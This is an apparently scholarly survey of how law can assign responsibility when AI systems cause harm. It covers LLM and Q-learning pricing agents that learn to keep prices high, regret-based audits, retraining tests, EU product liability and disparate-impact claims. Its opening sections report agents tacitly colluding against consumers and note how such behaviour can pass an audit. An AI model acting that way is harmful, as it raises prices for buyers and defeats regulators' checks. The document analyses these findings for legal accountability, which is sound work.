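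These results make it harder to prove that a manager chose high prices. Almost any business might tell a program not to undermine profitability, so a manager who didn't choose high prices would be about as likely to use those words as one who did. Stronger evidence would be that the manager tried both prompts, read that one of them made the rival stop cutting prices, and kept it for that reason.

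The same results make it easier to prove that the behaviour was foreseeable. The first version of the paper appeared in January 2024, so a firm that launched such a program two years later would struggle to claim that nobody could have known. The researchers quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Asking the model for reassurance is a weak precaution. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no.

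### How far the laboratory results apply

A seller's other choices can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models that read the full price history and set one price each period could keep prices high. Other models read a summary of their own profits and only occasionally set the probabilities from which the program drew prices. When these models competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. A firm might choose the second arrangement just because calling the model less often costs less. An investigator who has the prompt and the model but not these settings could easily predict the wrong outcome.

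The choice of model also affects the outcome. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in one market and ran it 20 times for each combination of models, using each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Four Claude sellers had a profit measure of 0.79, four Gemini sellers 0.72 and four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Four GPT sellers earned no more than they would have under competition, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Judged by profit alone, that market would look competitive, so an investigator should always check prices as well.

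Lee also found that the seller who raises prices may not profit most. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, while Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less. An investigator who asks only who benefited could therefore suspect the wrong firm.

Critics object that most of these experiments use near-identical sellers in tidy markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

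| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Some differences between sellers greatly weaken the effect, but a difference in model size hardly matters. Less reassuringly, Lee found that mixing models from different providers did not reliably lower profits, and that four sellers of the right kind came close to monopoly.

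Another objection is that firms may not use the programs that economists study. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and warns against equating high prices with collusion. Some programs charge high prices because of statistical mistakes, such as using a model in which the market doesn't react to what they do.

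Some evidence comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the simulations, though it does not show what the software had learned or what the owners expected. For an investigator, the research as a whole is good evidence that a careful firm should have tested for the problem, but much weaker evidence that a particular program caused a particular price.

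### Audits that ignore intent

American courts generally require proof of an agreement before they find that sellers colluded illegally, but two pricing programs can learn to avoid a price war without making an agreement. Some researchers have therefore proposed judging the prices themselves. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes requiring every seller's program to pass an audit based on *regret*, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

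In the vitamin example, the two pharmacies each charge $20 and earn $150 a day. Either could have earned $170 by charging $15 if its rival's price had stayed at $20, so its regret is $20 a day. A competing seller takes such opportunities, so its regret shrinks towards zero as it learns, while the regret of a seller that holds back for fear of retaliation stays at $20 a day.

The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret:

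calibrated regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here *pₜ* is the price the seller charged in round *t*, *uₜ(p)* is the profit that price *p* would have earned in that round, and *T* is the number of rounds. A replacement rule, such as "charge $15 whenever you charged $20", swaps each price for another wherever it occurs.

Comparing the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned is too lenient a test. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognise customers unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller would pass. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

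The audit needs no source code, but the seller must log the probability of each price as well as the price it charged. The auditor cannot observe what would have sold at a price the seller did not charge, so they estimate it from rounds in which the program happened to try that price. The original version of the audit required every price to have some chance of being used in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped that requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried.

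Both versions assume that the seller's cost stays fixed and lies within a range the regulator knows. The seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. Suppose a bottle of vitamins costs the pharmacy $10, but the regulator knows only that the cost is between $9 and $13. If the cost were $12, the pharmacy would earn $120 a day by charging $20 and $102 by undercutting, so it would have no regret at that cost and therefore passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness in simulations of Q-learning sellers, which failed the audit when the range was narrow and accurate but passed when the range extended far above their real cost.

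Passing the audit also does not guarantee low prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a market in which one seller uses a program that would pass the regret test and a competitor responds with a fixed pattern of prices. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and neither threatens the other. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) finds that some coordinated pricing produces no more regret than honest competition.

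Failing the audit is ambiguous too. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a seller can fail because its program has learned to retaliate or because the program makes statistical mistakes. The audit also covers one run of a program, so the same program might pass this year and fail next year.

The audit therefore cannot show which of the four verdicts is right, and its designers did not mean it to. It can still produce evidence for one of them. If the pharmacy's managers receive and understand a failed audit in March but leave the program running until December, they can no longer say they missed the problem.

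### The retraining test

An investigator who has the program's specification can find out how often it leads to the harmful behaviour by training the program again. Calvano and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say that agencies could obtain pricing algorithms by subpoena and test them in simulations of the industry. A *retraining test* has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the original objective, data, settings and market, and decide in advance what counts as the harmful result.
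2. Train the program many times, changing only the random seed.
3. Change one design choice and train it the same number of times again.
4. Compare how often the harmful result appears.

Suppose the investigator counts a run as harmful if its profit measure exceeds 0.5. With the original design, 95 of 100 runs are harmful. When the investigator stops the pharmacy's program from seeing the rival's last price, only 5 of 100 are. Allowing for chance, the true rates are probably between 89 and 98 percent for the original design and between 2 and 11 percent for the altered one. In this simulation, access to the rival's last price clearly raises the rate of harmful runs.

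This is strong evidence that the behaviour was foreseeable. If the engineers had trained the program once in a realistic simulation and looked at the profit measure, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem. If the original design had produced the problem in only 5 of 100 runs, they would probably have missed it in a single trial, and even ten trials would have given them only a 40 percent chance of seeing it. They would have needed 59 trials for a 95 percent chance. A court might not expect that much testing for vitamins, though it might for insulin.

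The test provides almost no evidence of anyone's state of mind. An engineer who wanted high prices and one who only wanted better forecasts could both have given the program the rival's price, and the harmful result would follow 95 percent of the time in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1. The investigator can still use the comparison to identify which decision to ask about. Whoever decided to include the rival's price may have explained why in their messages from that week.

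If the harmful behaviour is rare across runs, the investigator should also find out how many versions the firm trained before launch. Suppose the behaviour appears in 5 of 100 runs, yet the pharmacy's program has it. If the engineers trained one version and launched it, the cause was bad luck or interference. If they trained 20, the chance that at least one had the behaviour was 64 percent, and that version would probably have earned the most in testing. A team that always launched the most profitable version could have selected the behaviour without knowing it was there. The investigator should ask for the results of all 20 and find out whether anybody asked why the launched version earned so much more than the rest.

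The test also relies on hindsight. An investigator measures the gap between observed and competitive profit because somebody has already complained about prices. An engineer running the same simulation in 2018 might have checked only whether the program crashed. So the investigator has to ask what a careful engineer would have measured at the time, as well as what the measurement would have shown.

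The test often takes too much computing to be practical. Calvano and colleagues' programs took only seconds of computing to train, so they could run 1,000 sessions for each experiment. Keppo and colleagues used more than 2,000 hours of computing without training a model. Nobody will train a leading language model 100 times for a lawsuit, so when a program is built on one, the investigator can instead keep the model and repeat the simulated market with the same prompt, memory and settings. This tests the choices of the firm that used the model, but not those of the company that trained it, and it works only if the provider still offers the same version.

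Missing data is often the bigger obstacle. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that an authority may have all the code, prices and training data, or only part of the price history. With price history alone, the investigator has no program to retrain. Even complete records may not be enough if the program learned in a live market. The pharmacy's logs would show how customers and the rival reacted to the prices it charged, but a retrained program would try other prices, and nobody knows how customers and the rival would have reacted to those. The investigator has to simulate those reactions, and the pharmacy's lawyers will attack the simulation. The rival's program is especially hard to simulate because it belongs to another company, and a substitute may behave quite differently, as Calvano and colleagues found when they changed their programs' partners.

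If retraining is impossible, the firm's own experiments from before the launch may be the best substitute. Suppose the engineers trained five versions, all five learned to keep prices high, and the results went to the manager who approved the launch. Five runs give only a rough idea of how often it appears. But if the manager read the results, they prove that the manager had been told about the behaviour, which 100 new runs could not prove.

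## Assigning responsibility when intent cannot be shown

A retraining test may prove that a firm could have foreseen a harmful result without showing anyone's state of mind. Unless other evidence establishes intent, a claim that depends on it will fail. Many other claims can still proceed because they depend on what the program did, whom it harmed, or how carefully someone chose and monitored it.

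### Rules that define a wrong by what a device does

A regulator can act against a defeat device without proving that anyone meant to cheat. The 2007 EU regulation that governed the diesel cases covers any part of a car's design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, to adjust the emission controls. Such a part is a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". American rules use nearly the same words. The word "purpose" in the EU definition refers to the technical job of adjusting the controls, so a carmaker's motive is irrelevant.

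The EU regulation bans these devices with three exceptions:

- The car needs the device to protect the engine against damage or accident and to run safely.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The official tests substantially include the conditions in which the device operates.

The first exception lets carmakers argue about reasons again, since they can say they weakened the controls in cold weather to protect the engine. The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the exception narrowly. In December 2020 it held that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, so gradual clogging and wear do not count. In July 2022 it considered software that kept exhaust recirculation fully working only between 15 and 33°C. It held that the exception does not cover a device that would operate for most of the year in normal driving, even if the device protects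 the engine.

German car buyers could prove their claims more easily once they no longer had to show intent. Buyers of Volkswagens that recognised the official test could show that the company had deliberately deceived them, but a control that merely varied with temperature was not enough to prove this. In March 2023 the Court of Justice held that the EU rule also protects individual buyers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed claims for negligence, with compensation of 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price. A buyer who proved deliberate deception could return the car for a refund, less an amount for use.

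California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, partly applies the same approach to pricing. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method "used by two or more persons" that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids anyone to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another business into adopting its recommended prices. Lawsuits are also harder to dismiss early, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

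The two pharmacies whose separate programs learned not to undercut each other would probably escape this law, because they had no program in common. If both had rented the same program from one vendor, it could count as a common pricing algorithm, but a claimant would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. A rule based on what a program does covers only conduct that legislators anticipated, and no such rule prohibited charging housebound people more.

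### Judging by effects

A practice has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but harms one legally protected group more than others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" such requirements.

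A case usually has three steps. The claimant first identifies a practice and shows that it causes the disparity. The defendant then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If the defendant does, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less harm to the group. An investigator can use a trained model's behaviour as evidence at every step, because the steps concern what the model does and what a different model would have done.

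American law still allows disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, but the federal government has largely stopped bringing them. Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, while warning that a statistical gap alone is not enough. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the effects test from its lending rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private claimants can still sue over jobs and housing. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, so someone refused a mortgage has a more certain claim than someone refused a car loan.

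States can bring cases too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state had alleged that Earnest failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, and that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The case was settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

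### Strict liability and the choice to deploy

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither* describes how American law applies this rule to products. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, however much care the maker took. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An investigator needs the specification to prove a manufacturing defect and a workable alternative to prove a design defect, but doesn't need to prove anyone's motive in either case. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside these rules, but Gervais and Nay find that courts increasingly analyse AI systems as products.

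Bathaee argues against a general rule of strict liability for AI because such a rule makes sense only if the maker can predict the harm and then either prevent it or buy enough insurance. A toaster maker has data on how often toasters catch fire, but the maker of a black-box system may have no idea what it will do. Under strict liability, large companies could absorb the risk, while new ones might never enter the market.

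One reply is that the firm can still decide whether to use the system at all. Suppose a hospital's scheduling model saves it $2 million a year but causes delays that cost patients $3 million a year, and no reasonable precaution would prevent them. If the hospital is liable only for negligence, it keeps the model and gains $2 million a year. Under strict liability it would lose $1 million a year, so it would switch the model off or confine it to cases where delay does little harm. The hospital doesn't need to understand the model to make this decision, and an insurer can set a premium from the number of past claims without knowing why each delay happened.

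Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, reports the argument that strict liability gives the people closest to development a reason to find out the risks. Kim doesn't choose between strict liability and fault, but rejects the idea that an AI system causes harm by itself. People select the data, set the objective and decide where to use the result, so the harm remains traceable to human decisions. Responsibility is still hard to assign because many people in several companies make these decisions.

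These replies answer most, but not all, of Bathaee's objection. A new system has no history of claims, so its first insurer has to guess at the risk, and a small company may not be able to afford the resulting premium. Strict liability can also force a system that does more good than harm off the market if most of the good goes to people who don't pay the firm for it.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

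The European Union has chosen strict liability for software, within limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly covers software. It replaces a 1985 product liability law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive applies to anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or builds it for their own use, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

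A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that come from updates under their control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The directive compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. The pharmacy's customer could not use the directive to recover the extra $10 she paid for insulin.

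Suppose instead that the pharmacy develops an app that recommends insulin doses, and a patient who follows its advice ends up in hospital. She has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the pharmacy to present the material in a form that people can understand. Several presumptions may then help her:

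| What happens | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The app is defective |
| The app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The app is defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use, such as a recommendation of ten times the normal dose | The app is defective |
| The patient proves a defect, and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it | The defect caused the injury |
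| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever she could not fully prove: the defect, the causal link or both |

The pharmacy can rebut any of these. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the app was under its control. This is a harder test than reasonable care, because a firm is responsible for what it could have learned from the relevant research, even if it never read that research.

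Business groups have objected to the disclosure rules. The German chambers of commerce complained in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure and that companies will have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence. The plausibility requirement should stop the most speculative requests, but how much it protects companies will depend on how much evidence judges require to find a claim plausible.

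The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states had until 9 December to pass national laws, and some were going to miss the deadline. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

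These delays matter because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian would have to rely on the old act or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Judges must interpret the old act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany generally will. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumption about technical complexity easier to use.

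### Making the defendant explain

Courts shifted the burden of proof for opaque systems well before neural networks became a concern. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered the pay system of Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements. Employees could not tell how the company calculated the supplements, and women earned on average 6.85 percent less than men. The court held that if a pay system is totally lacking in transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

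Bathaee proposes something similar for cases that depend on a defendant's reasons. A firm that lets an opaque system act by itself would have to justify what the system did, and the system's past accuracy would not be enough. In the earlier example of software that removed a feature a competitor relied on, the company would have to prove it had a legitimate reason for removing the feature.

Shifting the burden of proof helps most when the defendant has better access to the evidence. It also determines who loses if the evidence has disappeared. If nobody can explain why the women were paid less, the women lose under the ordinary rule, but Danfoss loses under the court's rule. Danfoss may have done nothing wrong, but it chose the pay system and could have recorded how it worked.

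The EU directive helps claimants less on this point, because its presumption about undisclosed evidence applies only to evidence the defendant has. A firm that never kept records may be able to comply by saying so. The claimant would then have to use the presumption about technical complexity, or show that the firm broke a safety rule by not keeping logs.

### Treating poor supervision as the fault

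Bathaee would adjust the tests for intent and causation according to how transparent an AI system is and how closely people supervise it:

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual tests for intent and causation | Relying on a system one cannot understand becomes evidence about intent and about what harm was foreseeable |
| Less supervision | Carelessness in testing, limiting or monitoring the system is enough for liability | The creator or user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

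The standard for less closely supervised systems comes from the law on employers, who can be liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising someone. In the case of the trading program that retweeted misleading articles, investors would ask whether it was reasonable to let an unsupervised program post on Twitter at all. They would not have to prove that its designer planned to spread false stories.

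In dangerous settings, such as medical procedures and closely connected financial markets, Bathaee would go further and make the creator or user liable for the system as an employer is for an employee. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave the example of a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine. The customer can sue the owner because the owner gave the servant a general command to sell wine, even though he never told the servant to sell that wine to that customer.

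Bathaee prefers this scale to laws that would require a minimum level of transparency. More capable systems may become harder to understand, and such a law would then ban them or encourage companies to evade it. Regulators would also have to choose between designs, which engineers do better, and the cost of compliance would favour large firms. These are good objections to a rule that every model must be explainable, but they are much weaker against a duty to keep logs and test results, which a firm can do for any model.

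The scale has problems. Bathaee rejects general strict liability because makers cannot foresee what a black box will do, but would hold the user of an unsupervised black box liable for harm that the user could not foresee. Bathaee accepts that this amounts to strict liability in dangerous settings. The scale also depends on measuring how much supervision actually happens, since a loan officer who approves 300 of a model's decisions a day barely supervises it. Treating blind reliance as evidence of intent also goes too far if the law requires purpose, because people may rely on software blindly out of laziness.

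California has adopted a simpler, partly overlapping rule. AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", but can still offer evidence that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

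AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim. If a claim requires intent, the claimant still has to prove it. A firm can also still make much of the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. The law is most useful against a defendant who wants to blame the software and leave no person or company responsible.

### A lender with no records

Suppose a mortgage lender in California rents a model from a vendor and uses it to approve or refuse applications automatically. In one year, the model approves 72 percent of 1,000 white applicants and 54 percent of 1,000 Black applicants. An expert finds that much of the gap comes from one input, the number of times an applicant has moved house. Without it, the model would approve 71 percent of the white applicants and 65 percent of the Black applicants, and expected defaults would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1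 percent.

Nobody can find out why the input is there. The vendor's engineers have left, and both companies deleted their emails under ordinary policies before anyone complained. If somebody chose the input because it would exclude Black applicants, no evidence of that survives.

| Rule | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|
| Ban on intentional discrimination | Nobody |
| Rule defined by function | Nobody, unless a law already bans this input |
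| Disparate impact | The lender, because the other version works nearly as well |
| Strict liability, if a legislature extended it to lending | The lender or the vendor, depending on whom the statute named |
| EU Product Liability Directive, if this had happened in Europe | Nobody, because a refused loan is not a kind of damage it covers |
| Burden on the lender to justify the gap | The lender, which has no records to explain the input |
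| Negligent supervision | The lender if it never compared approval rates, though American courts often deny negligence claims for purely financial losses |
| Bathaee's scale | The lender, which let an opaque model decide by itself |

AB 316 isn't in the table because it would only prevent the lender and the vendor from blaming the model, without determining who pays.

Disparate impact is the applicants' best claim under existing law. They can bring it under the federal Fair Housing Act or under California's own housing law, which covers discriminatory effects "regardless of intent". The lender would argue that frequent moves predict default, and the applicants could respond with the expert's version of the model. The claim depends on access to the model, because the applicants could not have found the input or tested an alternative using only their refusal letters.

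The applicants would also need to work out who lost what. The expert's version would have approved 650 Black applicants instead of 540, so at least 110 lost a loan because of the input. If each paid $3,000 more for a mortgage elsewhere, the total loss is $330,000.

Dividing the loss between the companies raises the causation problem Kim describes. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that the vendor added the input and a 40 percent chance that the lender asked for it. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the company that more likely than not caused the loss pays for all of it, so the vendor owes $330,000. Under *proportional liability*, each company pays according to the probability that it was the cause, so the vendor owes $198,000 and the lender $132,000. Neither rule requires finding out why the input was there. For cases where an AI system acts autonomously, Shrestha would instead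 ask whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on its decision.

### Wrongs that still require a guilty mind

This evidence would not be enough to convict anyone at the lender of a crime that requires intent. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man took old bomb casings from a military practice range, believing that the air force had abandoned them, and sold them as scrap. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for stealing government property because the jury had not been allowed to decide whether he meant to steal. Legislatures have created some offences that require no guilty mind, mostly minor ones in areas such as food safety and traffic, but fraud, theft and murder all require one.

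Some civil claims also depend on a state of mind. A claim for deceit requires proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Constitutional challenges like the one in *Washington v. Davis* require discriminatory intent. In California, punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating for a loss, usually require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. If the defendant is a company, one of its officers, directors or managing agents must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. The refused applicants might therefore recover their losses but not punitive damages.

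Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could punish people for deploying inadequately controlled AI systems in high-risk settings, even if no harm follows. Prosecutors would then not have to show that anyone wanted a particular result. They would probably still need to prove recklessness, as they do under the Model Penal Code's offence of endangering another person. Such a law would help if somebody had ignored a warning or a failed test, but there is no record of that in the lender's case.

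A regulator can sometimes control the same conduct without a prosecution. Spoofing is a crime only if it is intended, so a trader whose program learned to spoof unprompted might be innocent. But EU law requires exchanges to be able to limit the ratio of a trader's orders to completed trades. Michael Coscia's programs cancelled nearly all their large orders, so they could have exceeded such a limit whatever he intended. He would have faced blocked orders or a fee for that, but sending him to prison required proof of intent.
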